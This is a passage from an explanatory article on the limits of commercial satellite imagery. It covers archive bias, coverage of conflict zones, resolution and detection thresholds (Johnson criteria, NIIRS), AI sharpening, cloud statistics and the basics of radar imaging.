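Musienko and colleagues explain the gap by cost. Every picture wears the satellite, uses time on the radio link to the ground and needs storage, so a company has little reason to take one it doesn't expect to sell. Most sharp pictures begin as a customer's order, so the archive is largely a record of what earlier customers wanted to see. Operators resell these archived pictures for less. UP42, a reseller, charges 29,000 credits for a new Planet scene of 25 square kilometres and 15,000 for an archived picture of the same area.

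If that is right, places with more people should have more pictures. Musienko and colleagues tested this across 1,726 provinces and similar regions, leaving out the Doves. They used a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. A region's size was by far the strongest predictor of how many images it had. Among regions of equal size, those with more households had more images, and the effect was clear though much smaller. More developed regions also had slightly more, but level of development on its own explained only about 2 per cent of the variation. Cloudier regions had slightly more images too, although the weather alone would produce fewer. Musienko and colleagues suggest this is because centres of business often lie on cloudy coasts.

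Most of Planet's pictures come from the Doves, which photograph everything below them. When Musienko and colleagues ran the regression on Planet's pictures alone, the effect of population disappeared and even reversed slightly. The bias towards populated places therefore seems to come from tasking rather than the orbits. The study's maps show many sub-metre images of India and Europe, but few of the Sahara, Siberia and the Arctic.

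The average satellite in the 30-to-50-centimetre group added about two images a day per million square kilometres in Africa, and about three in each of the other regions. Africa's ratio is higher than Europe's, at 14 per cent against 11, but the study's Europe includes Siberia, and Africa has fewer opportunities for its size because so much of it lies near the equator.

Even after pooling every operator's sub-metre satellites, Burke and colleagues found that Africa was already behind richer regions in 2019, before the Legion, Pelican and Gen-3 satellites launched. More satellites create more opportunities to take pictures everywhere, but the number taken in Africa will increase only as far as someone pays for them.

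War changes demand within weeks. Musienko and colleagues mapped the archived images of three conflict zones, without a statistical test, and found that the pictures followed the fighting:

- **Gaza:** The archives held no images for September 2023. The number jumped in October, after the Hamas attack on Israel, with clusters around the site of the Re'im music festival, Sderot and Khan Yunis. In November the clusters moved south towards Rafah, as the fighting did, and in December the total fell.
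- **Sudan:** In 2020 the few images clustered around Port Sudan, the main trading port, and the archaeological site of Kerma. After civil war broke out in April 2023, images of the capital, Khartoum, increased sharply, and a new cluster appeared in Darfur.
- **Ukraine:** Images were scarce in 2020. They increased along the Russian border at the end of 2021, before the invasion of February 2022, and then moved with the front line.

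Companies pointed their sub-metre satellites at Ukraine before the war began, because the Russian build-up had already attracted attention, but they turned them to Gaza after the attack. The archives don't include military images or commercial images that companies withheld, but the pictures on sale would have been little help to anyone looking for preparations in Gaza in the September before the attack.

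Large customers increasingly pay for steady monitoring of places they choose. Planet Labs reported that in August 2026 an AI developer renewed a contract under which Planet uses Pelican images to track the construction of data centres and chip factories around the world. According to SatNews, BlackSky sold a foreign defence customer a year of priority access to its satellites for nearly $30 million. Such contracts take up a fleet's capacity, making it even less likely that a high-resolution camera will be pointed at an empty valley on the day someone sets up camp there.

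A thin archive also limits what an analyst can learn from a new sharp image. Suppose a Dove's picture shows a new pale patch in that valley, and the analyst orders a sharp image that shows a building. If the previous sharp image is several years old, or there is none, the analyst will have to use the Doves' coarser pictures to work out whether the building went up last week or three years ago.

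## What can be recognised at each resolution

A 5-by-6-metre hut covers about 3 pixels in a Dove's picture, 120 in a picture with 50-centimetre pixels, and 333 in one with 30-centimetre pixels. In the first picture, an analyst may notice that a few pixels have changed colour since yesterday. In the second, the analyst can see a small building, and in the third, perhaps the ridge of its roof. Whether a sign of activity is "large enough to show", the second of the five conditions, therefore depends on how much the analyst needs to know about it.

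### Detecting, recognising and identifying

Detecting a hut means noticing that something is there. Recognising it means telling that it is a building and not a truck or a boulder. Identifying it means telling what kind of building it is, such as a dwelling rather than a store.

In 1957 and 1958 John Johnson, a US Army scientist who worked on night-vision equipment, measured how much detail people need to detect, recognise and identify a target. Volunteers looked at scale models through image intensifiers, and Johnson expressed the results in line pairs. A line pair is a dark line next to a light one, and takes up two pixels in a digital image. For an even chance of success, the volunteers needed about 1 line pair across the target for detection, 4 for recognition and 6.4 for identification.

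The hut's shorter side is 5 metres, so by the Johnson criteria an analyst would need pixels of 2.5 metres to detect it, 62 centimetres to recognise it and 39 centimetres to identify it. A 3-metre picture is slightly too coarse to detect the hut. A 50-centimetre picture is sharp enough to recognise it but not to identify it, and a 30-centimetre picture is sharp enough for both.

These thresholds are rough. Sjaardema, Smith and Birch write in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* that the criteria were adequate for the technology of 1958 but don't reflect current research. Later models add factors such as the weather, the rest of the scene and the object's position in it. Johnson's figures also describe how well people make out a target in front of them, which is easier than finding one in thousands of square kilometres of images.

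### The NIIRS scale

For satellite pictures, analysts more often use the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS), which grades a picture from 0 to 9 by what a trained person can do with it. According to *National imagery interpretability rating scales (NIIRS)* (1997), the scale arose because simple physical measures such as resolution did not predict a picture's usefulness well enough.

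The Federation of American Scientists' *National Image Interpretability Rating Scales* gives each level a ground resolved distance, the smallest separation at which two objects can still be told apart. This differs from GSD. The distance roughly halves from one level to the next, from 2.5–4.5 metres at level 3 to 20–40 centimetres at level 7.

The *Proceedings; XXI International Congress for Photogrammetry and Remote Sensing* give 4.5 as the usual rating for satellite pictures with a GSD of 1 metre. If halving the GSD adds one level and the cameras are otherwise equally good, the rating is about 4.5 − log₂(GSD in metres).

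The table compares the estimates with tasks from the US IRARS Committee's *Civil NIIRS Reference Guide*. The guide gives ratings to one decimal place but warns analysts not to put much weight on differences of 0.1 or 0.2.

| Picture | Estimated rating | Pixels covering the hut | Tasks possible at about that rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove, 3 m | 2.4–2.9 | 3 | Detect ground cleared for a large new facility (2.7); detect a two-lane improved road (2.9) |
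| 50 cm | 5.5 | 120 | Tell wheel tracks from tank tracks (5.1); identify fallen utility poles (5.5) |
| 30 cm | 6.2 | 333 | Detect a closed gate across a single-lane road (6.0); detect a person standing alone (6.2) |

The guide gives a NIIRS rating of 3.3 for detecting a house or barn on a farm, which corresponds to pixels of about 2.3 metres. That is close to the 2.5 metres the Johnson criteria give for the hut. Both methods suggest that the Doves' pictures are slightly too coarse to show a single small building reliably. However, NIIRS is mainly for black-and-white pictures, and the Doves record eight colour bands, which can reveal a change too small to have a visible shape.

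### Advertised and actual sharpness

The table gives the Doves a range of ratings because their cameras' GSD is 3.7 to 4.2 metres, although the finished pictures are resampled to 3 metres. The hut covers only about two of the original pixels. Resampling produces 1.5 to 2 times as many pixels as the camera recorded but adds no detail. A small telescope also blurs the picture, and in a satellite as small as a SuperDove, this blur usually limits the detail more than the pixel size does.

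An image's advertised resolution can be a poor guide to what can be recognised in it. *Delineate Anything Flow*, a 2025 study, describes a program that traced field boundaries in Ukraine using pictures from several satellites. When the researchers enlarged Sentinel-2's 10-metre pictures to 2.5-metre pixels by simple interpolation, the results came close to those from Planet's 3-metre pictures. They attributed Planet's remaining advantage mainly to its sharper original images, rather than to pixel size alone.

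WorldView Legion belongs to the 30-centimetre class, but the GSD of its black-and-white band is 34 centimetres when the satellite is pointed straight down. The hut then covers about 260 pixels, compared with 333 at 30 centimetres. When the satellite tilts by 30 degrees, each pixel covers roughly 40 by 47 centimetres, and the hut covers only about 160 pixels. The Polar Geospatial Center lists a GSD of 1.36 metres for Legion's colour bands, so the hut's colour comes from about 16 pixels, which software blends with the sharper black-and-white band.

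### Why GSD is not the smallest visible object

A pixel records roughly the average brightness of the ground it covers. Suppose dry soil reflects 20 per cent of sunlight and a new metal sheet reflects 60 per cent. A sheet 1.5 metres square fills a quarter of a 3-metre pixel and raises its average from 20 to 30 per cent. An analyst could easily notice that the pixel had become 50 per cent brighter, but couldn't tell from the picture that a metal sheet was the cause. A thatched roof that reflects as much light as the surrounding soil could fill several pixels and still be nearly invisible.

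The IRARS guide gives a rating of 5.1 for identifying individual lines painted on a road, which corresponds to pixels of about 66 centimetres. Such lines are usually only 10 to 15 centimetres wide, but they can be identified because they are bright, long and on a dark background.

By contrast, *Vehicle detection and counting from VHR satellite images* (2019) reports that some vehicles, especially dark ones, were hardly discernible to the human eye even in very sharp satellite images. The ground also affects what can be seen. The IRARS guide gives detecting a jeep trail a rating of 3.3 in general, 4.1 in scrub and 4.5 across bare soil. By the estimate above, an analyst would need 1-metre pixels to see the trail on bare soil, but 2.3-metre pixels might be enough in the general case.

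The position of the pixels also matters for an object as small as the hut. If its walls run parallel to the pixel edges, then two times out of three the hut fills one 3-metre pixel completely and parts of eight others. Otherwise it fills no pixel completely and covers parts of six. Because Planet can misplace an image on the map by several metres, the next day's picture will probably divide the hut differently.

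Shadows can reveal an object or hide it. From above, a standing person measures about 50 by 30 centimetres, or one or two pixels at 30-centimetre resolution. If the Sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, the person also casts a shadow about 1.7 metres long, which adds five or six pixels. But a hut in the shadow of a cliff is hard to see because it reflects little light and casts no shadow of its own.

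The imagery company Earth-i warns that two images marketed at a similar resolution may not show the same detail over varied terrain, because slopes change the angle between the camera and the surface.

### From a cleared hectare to a person

The table applies the same arithmetic to other signs of activity. The sizes are typical, and the last two columns assume a clear view and good contrast. "Sharp picture" means one with pixels of 30 to 50 centimetres, from satellites such as Legion, Pelican, SkySat or Pléiades Neo.

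| Sign | Size | Pixels at 3 m | Pixels at 50 cm | Pixels at 30 cm | Dove picture | Sharp picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared hectare | 100 × 100 m | 1,100 | 40,000 | 111,000 | Object with a clear outline | Object, with machines and buildings on it |
| New dirt road | 6 m × 1 km | 670 | 24,000 | 67,000 | Line | Object, often with wheel tracks |
| Smoke | 20 × 100 m | 220 | 8,000 | 22,000 | Pale streak | Pale streak, perhaps with its source |
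| Hut | 5 × 6 m | 3 | 120 | 333 | Change of colour | Object |
| Family tent | 4 × 4 m | 2 | 64 | 178 | Change of colour at best | Object |
| Small boat | 5 × 2 m | 1 | 40 | 111 | Bright dot on dark water | Object |
| Car | 4.5 × 1.8 m | 1 | 32 | 90 | Change of colour at best | Object |
| Person | 50 × 30 cm | 0.02 | 0.6 | 1.7 | Nothing | A dot at 30 cm |

**A cleared hectare** shows up easily in the Doves' pictures. Oil and gas well sites in the Canadian province of Alberta are about that size, typically 70 to 120 metres across. Seth, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Alberta Wells Dataset*, matched records of more than 213,000 wells to 3-metre Planet pictures and trained programs to find the sites. They report promising results but considerable room for improvement. Many of the wells were abandoned or suspended, so a fresh clearing in a forest should be easier to find. An analyst would recognise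 it as a clearing, but might need a sharper picture to tell whether it was a farm or a drilling site.

**A new road** 6 metres wide is only two pixels across in a Dove's picture, but it stands out because it runs for hundreds of pixels. The IRARS guide gives ratings of 3.0 for a two-lane unimproved road and 3.1 for a trail cut through forest. Both are slightly above the estimates for the Doves, but the Doves' colour bands should help to separate fresh soil from green forest. A single vehicle's track across a desert would probably not show. A footpath through grassland has a rating of 5.1, so it takes one of the sharper satellites to see it.

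**Tents** show up in the Doves' pictures when there are enough of them. Glazer, Hacheme and colleagues (2025), in *TEMPO*, mapped the density of buildings worldwide every three months from Planet mosaics with 4.7-metre pixels. Their maps show rapid growth at Camp Métché in eastern Chad, which opened in late 2023 and houses tens of thousands of refugees from Sudan. Each tent there covers about one pixel. One family's tent alone in a valley would be easy to miss, but the camp's tents form a dense grid on formerly sparse ground. To count the dwellings, an analyst needs a picture of NIIRS level 6, or pixels of about 35 centimetres.

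**A parked car** is smaller than one of the Doves' pixels. The IRARS guide rates detecting an automobile at 3.7, which corresponds to pixels of about 1.7 metres. The Federation of American Scientists' list puts detecting one in a car park at level 5, which corresponds to about 70 centimetres. The two lists disagree considerably, but the Doves' pixels are too large for either. An articulated lorry covers about 40 square metres, more than the hut, and has a rating of 3.3.

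Moving vehicles are a partial exception because the SuperDove records its colours one after another, so a moving car appears in a slightly different place in each and leaves a small rainbow. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car moves almost 3 metres in a tenth of a second. Van Etten (2024), in *Vehicle Vectors and Traffic Patterns from Planet Imagery*, used this effect to detect moving vehicles and estimate their speed and direction. Both parked and moving cars were reliably visible in SkySat's half-metre pictures but far harder to find in SuperDove's.

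**A small boat** of 15 to 20 feet (about 4.6 to 6 metres) in open water requires level 4 on the NIIRS scale, or pixels of about 1.4 metres. The Doves' pixels are coarser, but a white boat on a dark lake could still brighten one, as could a breaking wave. *Detection of Moving Objects in Earth Observation Satellite Images* (Keto and Watters, 2024) found that SuperDove pictures can be used to detect aeroplanes, cars and boats and measure their movement. Keto and Watters had to work out the timing indirectly because Planet's stacked pictures don't carry a separate time for each frame.

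**Smoke** may spread over hundreds of pixels, so its thin, changing shape is more of a problem than its size. A plume from burning brush would probably appear as a pale streak in a Dove's picture, while the thin smoke of a cooking fire might not appear at all. A program may also discard smoke if it ignores every pixel marked as haze in Planet's mask, which sorts pixels into clear, cloud, haze, cloud shadow and snow.

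### How accuracy falls as pixels grow

In *You Only Look Twice*, Van Etten (2018) tested how well a program finds cars as images get coarser. The test used aerial images of about 20,000 cars in Utah, with 15-centimetre pixels. Van Etten blurred and shrank the images to imitate twelve coarser GSDs of up to 3 metres, then trained a separate model for each. The F1 score combines the share of reported cars that are real with the share of real cars that the program finds, and a perfect score is 1.

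| GSD | Pixels across a 3 m car | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cm | 20 | 0.92 |
| 60 cm | 5 | 0.87 |
| 3 m | 1 | 0.27 |

Accuracy fell slowly until a car was about 5 pixels across, and then more than twice as fast for each added metre of GSD. A model trained only on 30-centimetre pictures did much worse on coarser ones than models trained at those resolutions. Real satellites may do worse than the 3-metre results suggest, because the pictures began as sharp aerial photographs and Van Etten already knew where the cars were. Detection programs have improved since 2018, and a newer one might raise the score at 3 metres, but one pixel contains very little information about a parked car.

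Identifying an object takes more detail than detecting it. In *From Pixels to Planes*, Ciolino and Maddox (2024) trained a program to find aircraft and sort them into 120 types, using 8,123 images with simulated GSDs from 30 centimetres to 2.4 metres. They concluded that most types required a GSD of 86 centimetres or finer, particularly those with wingspans under 20 metres. As the images became coarser, the program missed more aircraft and misidentified more, though its accuracy fell much less for large airliners.

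For buildings, researchers have tested finished maps rather than the same pictures at different GSDs. *A Comparative Assessment of Global Building and Settlement Datasets* (Balogun, Gevaert and colleagues, 2026) compared seven maps with reference outlines in 135 places. A building usually counted as found only if the mapped and reference outlines overlapped by at least half of their combined area. The Global Building Atlas, which relies partly on PlanetScope, had a median F1 score of 0.56. It found 72 per cent of the buildings in a typical place, but only 53 per cent of the buildings it listed matched a real one. Overture Maps, which combines volunteers' work with outlines that programs drew from sharper pictures, had a median score of 0.79.

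Resolution isn't the only cause of that gap. Overture shares sources with some of the reference outlines, which may inflate its score, and some maps are older than others. Still, the results suggest that the hut would be hard to map, because the atlas did worse where most buildings were smaller than 80 square metres, and the hut covers 30. Balogun and colleagues left out buildings under 20 square metres.

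Lahrichi, Allabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Global Building Area Estimation Products*, reached a different ranking. They checked four maps against 1.49 million buildings outlined by hand in sharp Maxar pictures. The most accurate was either the Global Building Atlas or TEMPO, depending on the measure, and both use Planet's coarser pictures. This is probably because they measured the total area of buildings in squares roughly 77 to 100 metres wide instead of checking each outline. Coarse pictures can show fairly well how much of a neighbourhood buildings cover, even when they don't show where one house ends and the next begins. All four maps were significantly less accurate in Africa and Asia.

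In its developers' tests, TEMPO achieved F1 scores of 0.85 worldwide and 0.88 in a group of mostly poorer countries when detecting whether squares about 38 metres wide contained any buildings. Glazer and colleagues warn that it can miss small, isolated or low-contrast structures, including traditional housing. TEMPO also uses Overture's existing map as an input, and its error more than tripled when the researchers removed it. A new hut in an empty valley would not be on that map, so TEMPO would probably do worse there than its published scores suggest.

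### What AI sharpening can add

Super-resolution programs turn a coarse picture into one with smaller pixels. They are trained on pairs of coarse and sharp pictures, and they fill in the detail that a sharp picture would probably contain, so the result is partly a guess. Two small huts side by side and one larger hut might produce almost the same few pixels in a Dove's picture, so a program has to choose between them based on what is common in its training pictures. *Adaptive and Detection-Aware Super-Resolution for Small Object Detection* (2026) points out that such methods cannot recover real detail that the original picture has lost.

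Sharpening can still help a program use the detail a picture already has. *The Effects of Super-Resolution on Object Detection Performance in Satellite Imagery* (Shermeyer and Van Etten, 2018) tested object detection on sharpened and unsharpened pictures. According to the summary in *When Bigger is Worse* (2026), the average detection score fell from 0.53 at 30 centimetres to 0.11 at 4.8 metres. Sharpening helped most when the original picture was already sharp, raising the score by 13 to 36 per cent when 30-centimetre pictures were sharpened to 15 centimetres. It is therefore little use for finding a hut in a Dove's picture.

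AI sharpening can also work well for things that cover large areas. *InfScene-SR* (2026) compared maps of iceplant, a spreading ground plant, made from sharpened images and from real sharp ones. On a scale where 1 means perfect overlap with the plant's true extent, the maps from sharpened images scored 0.755 and those from real ones 0.758. Simple enlargement without AI already scored 0.725.

A sharpened picture that looks better isn't necessarily more useful. Developers usually judge them by how closely they match real pictures, but *Adaptive and Detection-Aware Super-Resolution* found that better scores on such measures did not automatically improve object detection. *Super-resolution as Spatial Downscaling* (2026) notes that evidence from practical tasks with satellite pictures is scarce and comes mainly from object detection.

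Programs that generate realistic detail can also invent objects. *VHA* (Ryou, Ha and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for such inventions, in which an AI model answers questions about the sharpened picture and a real sharp picture of the same scene. The test agreed closely with people's judgements, but it requires the real picture. If there were no recent sharp picture of a valley, an analyst would have to order one to find out whether a roof in the sharpened picture was real.

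Sharpening can make the ground appear to have changed when it hasn't. Planet added sharpening and super-resolution to its mosaics in 2022, and Glazer and colleagues list such updates among the factors that complicate comparisons over time. A program comparing mosaics from before and after the update could wrongly flag crisper edges as new construction.

Combining many pictures of the same place is more promising, because each samples the ground at slightly different points and adds real information. Google's Open Buildings Temporal map uses a series of 10-metre Sentinel-2 pictures for each year, and Balogun and colleagues list its effective resolution as 4 metres. The method works better for a hut that has stood for months than for one built yesterday, which appears in only one picture.

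## Cloud, darkness and radar

Cloud can completely hide a hut that would cover 333 pixels in a sharp picture. About half of the world's land is under cloud at any moment, so a place that the Dove satellites photograph every day can still go days without a usable picture, or weeks in the wet tropics. Radar works through cloud and in the dark, but no fleet uses it to image all land daily in fine detail.

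### How long a clear view takes

Suppose a satellite passes once a day, and each pass has a probability p of being clear, whatever the weather was the day before. The mean wait for a clear view is then 1/p days, and the chance of getting none in n days is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.3, the mean wait is 3.3 days and the chance of a week without a clear view is about 8 per cent. If p is 0.1, the mean wait is ten days, and the chance of no clear view is about 48 per cent over a week and about 4 per cent over a month.

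Real waits are longer because cloud lingers. A cloudy day is more likely to follow another cloudy day than a clear one, so the failures come in runs. To get a rough idea of the effect, suppose that each day there is an even chance that the sky stays as it was the day before, and otherwise the weather starts afresh. The share of clear days is the same as before, but the waits grow considerably:

| Chance that a pass is clear | Weather | Mean wait | No clear view in a week | No clear view in a month |
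|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Independent days | 2 days | 0.8% | Almost nil |
| 50% | Cloud lingers | 3 days | 9% | Almost nil |
| 30% | Independent days | 3.3 days | 8% | Almost nil |
| 30% | Cloud lingers | 5.7 days | 26% | 0.6% |
| 10% | Independent days | 10 days | 48% | 4% |
| 10% | Cloud lingers | 19 days | 66% | 20% |

Cloud also tends to hide neighbouring places at the same time. Slawik, Adelizzi and Koretsky (2019), in *Value of Open-Source Data on Clouds to Remote Surveillance Planning*, found that cloud cover over the Baltic region was statistically similar at places up to tens of kilometres apart, and became dissimilar only over hundreds. Tilting the camera helps little, because large clouds cause most of the blockage, not scattered ones with gaps between them.

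### Cloud over land

*Spatial and Temporal Distribution of Clouds Observed by MODIS* (King, Platnick and colleagues, 2013) reports that cloud covered about 55 per cent of the land on average and 72 per cent of the ocean, based on up to 12 years of images from NASA's two MODIS instruments. *Remotely Sensed High-Resolution Global Cloud Dynamics for Predicting Ecosystem and Biodiversity Distributions* (Wilson and Jetz, 2016) maps cloud cover from 15 years of MODIS images in squares about a kilometre across. In the median square, the instruments recorded cloud 51 per cent of the time.

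Sharper cameras give lower figures for cloud cover. *Global Revisit Interval Analysis of Landsat-8 -9 and Sentinel-2A -2B Data* reports average cloud cover of 41 per cent over land in Landsat 8's daytime images from 2018. Part of the difference comes from pixel size, because a program may mark a whole one-kilometre pixel as cloudy when a small cloud fills only part of it. *Global Evaluation of the Suitability of MODIS-Terra Detected Cloud Cover* (2020) cites a comparison in which the cloud fraction from MODIS was 18 percentage points higher than that from a 15-metre camera on the same satellite. For a hut at a typical place, p is probably between 0.5 and 0.6, before subtracting for haze and cloud shadow.

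The Doves' median interval between images is 30.3 hours. If p is 0.5, the mean wait is about two and a half days, or nearly four if cloud lingers as in the table. These figures may be slightly too long, because the interval Roy and colleagues measured already includes some of the delay that cloud causes.

Many regions differ greatly from the average. Wilson and Jetz found cloud at least 80 per cent of the time in equatorial South America, the Congo basin and Southeast Asia. In tropical and subtropical forests, monthly cloud cover varies little over the year, so there is no reliably clear season to wait for. Monsoon India has some of the strongest seasonal swings on Earth. If a place there is clear on 90 per cent of winter days and 10 per cent of summer days, it averages 50 per cent over the two seasons, but about half of its summer weeks would pass without a clear view.

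Cloud is a problem in richer, cooler countries too. Sanchez, Mena and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of Sentinel-2 Spatial and Temporal Coverage*, examined a year of Sentinel-2 images for 8,934 sample sites. They rated a site's coverage as low if fewer than half of its images were at least half free of cloud and cloud shadow:

| Continent | Sites with low coverage in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Europe | 30% |
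| Asia | 16% |
| South America | 15% |
| Africa | 12% |
| Australia | 5% |
| North America | 3% |

Europe's poor result partly reflects where the sample sites were, since they came from a dataset built for mapping land cover and were not chosen at random. Still, it suggests that getting a clear picture of a new camp in a European forest could easily take as long as it would in much of Africa.

### Whether more passes give more clear pictures

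Musienko and colleagues describe two studies of public satellites that disagree on this point. Sudmanns, Tiede and colleagues (2019) examined the records of about 1.36 million Sentinel-2 scenes from 2017 in *Assessing global Sentinel-2 coverage dynamics and data availability for operational Earth observation*. The satellites photographed mainland Europe and Africa twice as often as most of the world, but Europe did not necessarily get clear scenes more often. The average gap between clear scenes was under two weeks across much of Africa and the Near East, and two to six weeks in Europe and in most of Asia and the Americas.

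Li and Roy (2017), in *A Global Analysis of Sentinel-2A, Sentinel-2B and Landsat-8 Data Revisit Intervals*, calculated that combining the three satellites would cut the typical interval between passes to 2.9 days, and argued that this would give more chances to take clear pictures.

The two findings are compatible. Li and Roy left cloud out of their calculation, so they counted opportunities to take a picture, not clear pictures. Sudmanns and colleagues compared regions with different weather. Their comparison shows that extra passes did not make up for Europe's cloud, but it does not show that those passes added no clear scenes. They also counted a scene as clear only if cloud covered less than a tenth of a tile 100 kilometres on a side, whereas a single hut can be seen through a gap of only a few metres. The recorded cloud cover was also wrong in high, bare mountains, where one nearly cloudless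 Himalayan scene was listed as about 90 per cent cloud.

A better test is to count clear views of the same places as the number of passes rises. Flores-Anderson, Cardille and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial and Temporal Availability of Cloud-free Optical Observations in the Tropics*, did this for every 30-metre square across 59 million square kilometres of the tropics. In 2017, when most of their images came from Landsat, the median square had 15 clear observations. Sentinel-2 contributed consistently from 2019, and by 2021 the median had risen to 49. More passes gave more clear views, which fits the rise that Burke and colleagues found for pixels of 1 to 5 metres.

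Long gaps between clear observations remained. Flores-Anderson and colleagues took each square's longest gap in the year and found that it averaged about 100 days in the parts of Asia where forest is disappearing fastest, and about 120 days in Oceania. A quarter of the tropics had 32 or fewer clear observations in 2021. If 32 clear days fell at random through the year, a gap of 100 days would occur in only about one year in 1,500. The gaps are long because cloudy days cluster together, and extra satellite passes on those days show only cloud.

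Passes at different hours of the day help more against cloud. *New generation geostationary satellite observations support seasonality in greenness of the Amazon evergreen forests* counted clear views of the Amazon forest in 2018 from a geostationary weather satellite that photographed the region about every 15 minutes. Between 9 a.m. and 3 p.m., an average pixel had 23.6 clear views in February, in the wet season, and 58.7 in September. At 10:30 alone, around the time a mid-morning satellite would pass, it had about one in February and 2.5 in September. Even in the wet season, every pixel had at least five clear views in the month.

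The study's standard for a clear view was strict, and the weather satellite's pixels are at least hundreds of metres wide, so a small cloud can spoil one. A Dove might therefore get more than one clear view a month. But adding more Doves at 10:30 would help much less than adding some at noon and some at three.

### A capital city under cloud

Indonesia is building a new capital, Nusantara, in East Kalimantan on Borneo, one of the cloudiest places on Earth. *From Forest to Future Capital* tracked the construction of its government district from 2021 to 2026 with PlanetScope images. The researchers wanted just one complete, cloud-free image of the district per year, and chose from near-daily images taken between January and June.

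The researchers found a suitable single image only for 2023 and 2024. For each of the other four years, they combined two to four images from different dates, then replaced the remaining cloudy patches by hand. If there was roughly one candidate image a day, the chance that a given image showed the whole district without cloud was probably well under 1 per cent.

The researchers first tried an automatic method that takes the median value of each pixel across all the images, assuming that most images show the ground rather than cloud. It failed because so many images were contaminated that the median often showed haze or shadow instead. Planet's mask, which should mark unusable pixels, also missed some thin haze and shadow. Both failures matter for any program that has to search such a region for changes without a person checking each image.

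However, the study does not measure how often a small place in the district was visible. The researchers needed about 80 square kilometres to be clear at once, and many of the images they rejected must have shown parts of that area well. Cloud also did not hide the city for long. The images they used showed developed land growing from 1.1 to 8.3 square kilometres over the five years, and cleared land more than doubling between 2023 and 2024. Cloud delays the detection of lasting changes like these, but it can hide a camp that stands for two weeks the whole time it is there.

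Planet's three-month mosaics give some idea of how long the delay can be. Each combines the best pictures of a place from a whole quarter. In the mosaic for July to September 2023, Glazer and colleagues found some cloud in 16 per cent of the tiles, which are about 19 kilometres on a side, but in only 0.43 per cent of all pixels. So within three months the Doves got at least one reasonably clear view of nearly all the land they cover. (Planet picks pictures for their overall appearance, so some of the cloudy pixels may have been clear on another day.)

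### Night, low sun and the hours between passes

An optical satellite needs sunlight as well as a clear sky. Li and Roy found that at the December solstice, Landsat 8 and the Sentinel-2 satellites make no daylight passes north of about 67.7 degrees, a line that runs through northern Scandinavia, Siberia and Alaska. At the June solstice the southern limit is about 62.1 degrees, and little besides Antarctica lies beyond it.

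South of the northern limit, the winter Sun rises but may be too low to be much use. When it is 5 degrees above the horizon, flat ground receives about 9 per cent of the direct light it would get with the Sun overhead. A hut 3 metres high casts a shadow 34 metres long, which could help an analyst find it in open snow. But a 20-metre tree casts a shadow about 230 metres long, so a clearing the size of a football pitch could lie entirely in the shadow of the surrounding forest. The Doves' 10-degree limit avoids these conditions but causes the winter gap in northern countries.

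Cloud can block the view even after daylight returns. *Can time-series of Landsat data be used to map the onset of growth at 78°N?* looked for usable images of a valley in Svalbard, the Norwegian islands in the Arctic, from May to September 2014. Because satellite tracks crowd together near the pole, Landsat took 117 images in those five months, but only 17 showed any part of the valley free of cloud.

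At lower latitudes, the main gap in coverage is outside mid-morning, the only time Planet's Doves pass. Skies over land are at least clearer then, as King and colleagues found up to 20 per cent more cloud at 13:30 than at 10:30. An event that starts and finishes between passes leaves at most a trace, such as a lorry's track across wet ground. Anyone who wants to avoid the cameras can look up the satellites' orbits and cover machinery with a tarpaulin before they pass. Dense foliage and roofs also hide whatever is beneath them, at any hour and in any weather.

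### How radar makes a picture

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) removes most of the dependence on weather and daylight. It builds a picture from echoes in five steps:

1. **Sending pulses.** The satellite sends several thousand microwave pulses a second towards the ground on one side of its track. The echo from a place 600 kilometres away returns after about 4 thousandths of a second.
2. **Sorting by distance.** Places farther from the satellite return their echoes later. Each pulse sweeps through a range of frequencies, and the wider the range, the finer the differences in distance that the radar can measure. To separate two objects 25 centimetres apart along the beam, it needs a range of about 600 megahertz.
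3. **Recording along the track.** Two huts at the same distance, one slightly ahead of the satellite and the other slightly behind, return their echoes at the same instant. But as the satellite flies on, it gets closer to the first and farther from the second, so the waves in their echoes shift in different ways.
4. **Combining the echoes.** For each spot on the ground, a computer works out the pattern of shifts that an object there would produce, and adds up the echoes that match it. Echoes from other spots largely cancel out.
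5. **Drawing the picture.** The strength of the combined echo becomes the brightness of the pixel.

A radar image is grainy even when the radar works perfectly. A pixel of bare soil contains many small surfaces whose echoes may reinforce each other or cancel out, so neighbouring pixels of the same field can differ greatly in brightness. Averaging several pixels smooths out this "speckle" but loses detail. In steep terrain, a slope facing the satellite appears squashed, and the ground behind it may return no echo.

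The US Congressional Budget Office's *Alternatives for Military Space Radar* (2007) notes that radar images can be harder to interpret than ordinary ones, and that heavy rain or snow can make them worse. The strength of the echo also depends on what an object is made of. A metal hut usually returns a strong echo, while a fabric tent may return very little.

### Detail against area

Like a camera, a radar covers less area when it records finer detail, but for a different reason. In strip mode, the beam points steadily to one side and moves with the satellite. To record detail of a given size along the track, the satellite has to send at least one pulse each time it travels that distance. At about 7.5 kilometres a second, 3-metre detail requires a pulse at least every 0.4 milliseconds. All the echoes from one pulse have to arrive before the echoes from the next, or those from the far edge of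 the strip will overlap with those from the near edge.

The strip can therefore be at most c/2v times as wide as the finest detail, where c is the speed of light and v is the satellite's speed. This ratio is about 20,000, which limits the strip to about 60 kilometres with 3-metre detail and about 20 kilometres with 1-metre detail. These widths are measured along the slanting beam. The widths on the ground are typically one and a half to two times as great, but real radars stay well inside the limit. Images from the optical satellites Sentinel-2 and WorldView Legion are both about 29,000 pixels wide, so radar and optical satellites have a fairly similar trade-off between sharpness and width. Engineers can loosen the radar limit by receiving with several beams at once, but this requires a larger and more expensive satellite.

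The satellite gets its finest detail in spotlight mode, keeping the beam on one place as it flies past. With a wavelength of 3 centimetres and a distance of 600 kilometres, 25-centimetre detail takes about 36 kilometres of flight, or nearly five seconds. The scene is typically only about 5 kilometres long, which the satellite passes in less than a second, so while imaging one scene it passes roughly six others of the same size without recording them. Scan mode, at the other extreme, switches the radar between several neighbouring strips. The picture is much wider but less detailed, because each strip gets only part of the satellite's time.

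### The radar fleets

The table gives rounded figures from the operators' specifications of about 2025. "Detail" means the smallest separation at which two bright points remain distinct, which is comparable but not identical to GSD.

| Fleet | Sharpest common mode | Wider mode | Interval at one place |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICEYE (Finland) | 25 cm, 5 × 5 km | 3 m, 30 × 50 km | Hours, if ordered |
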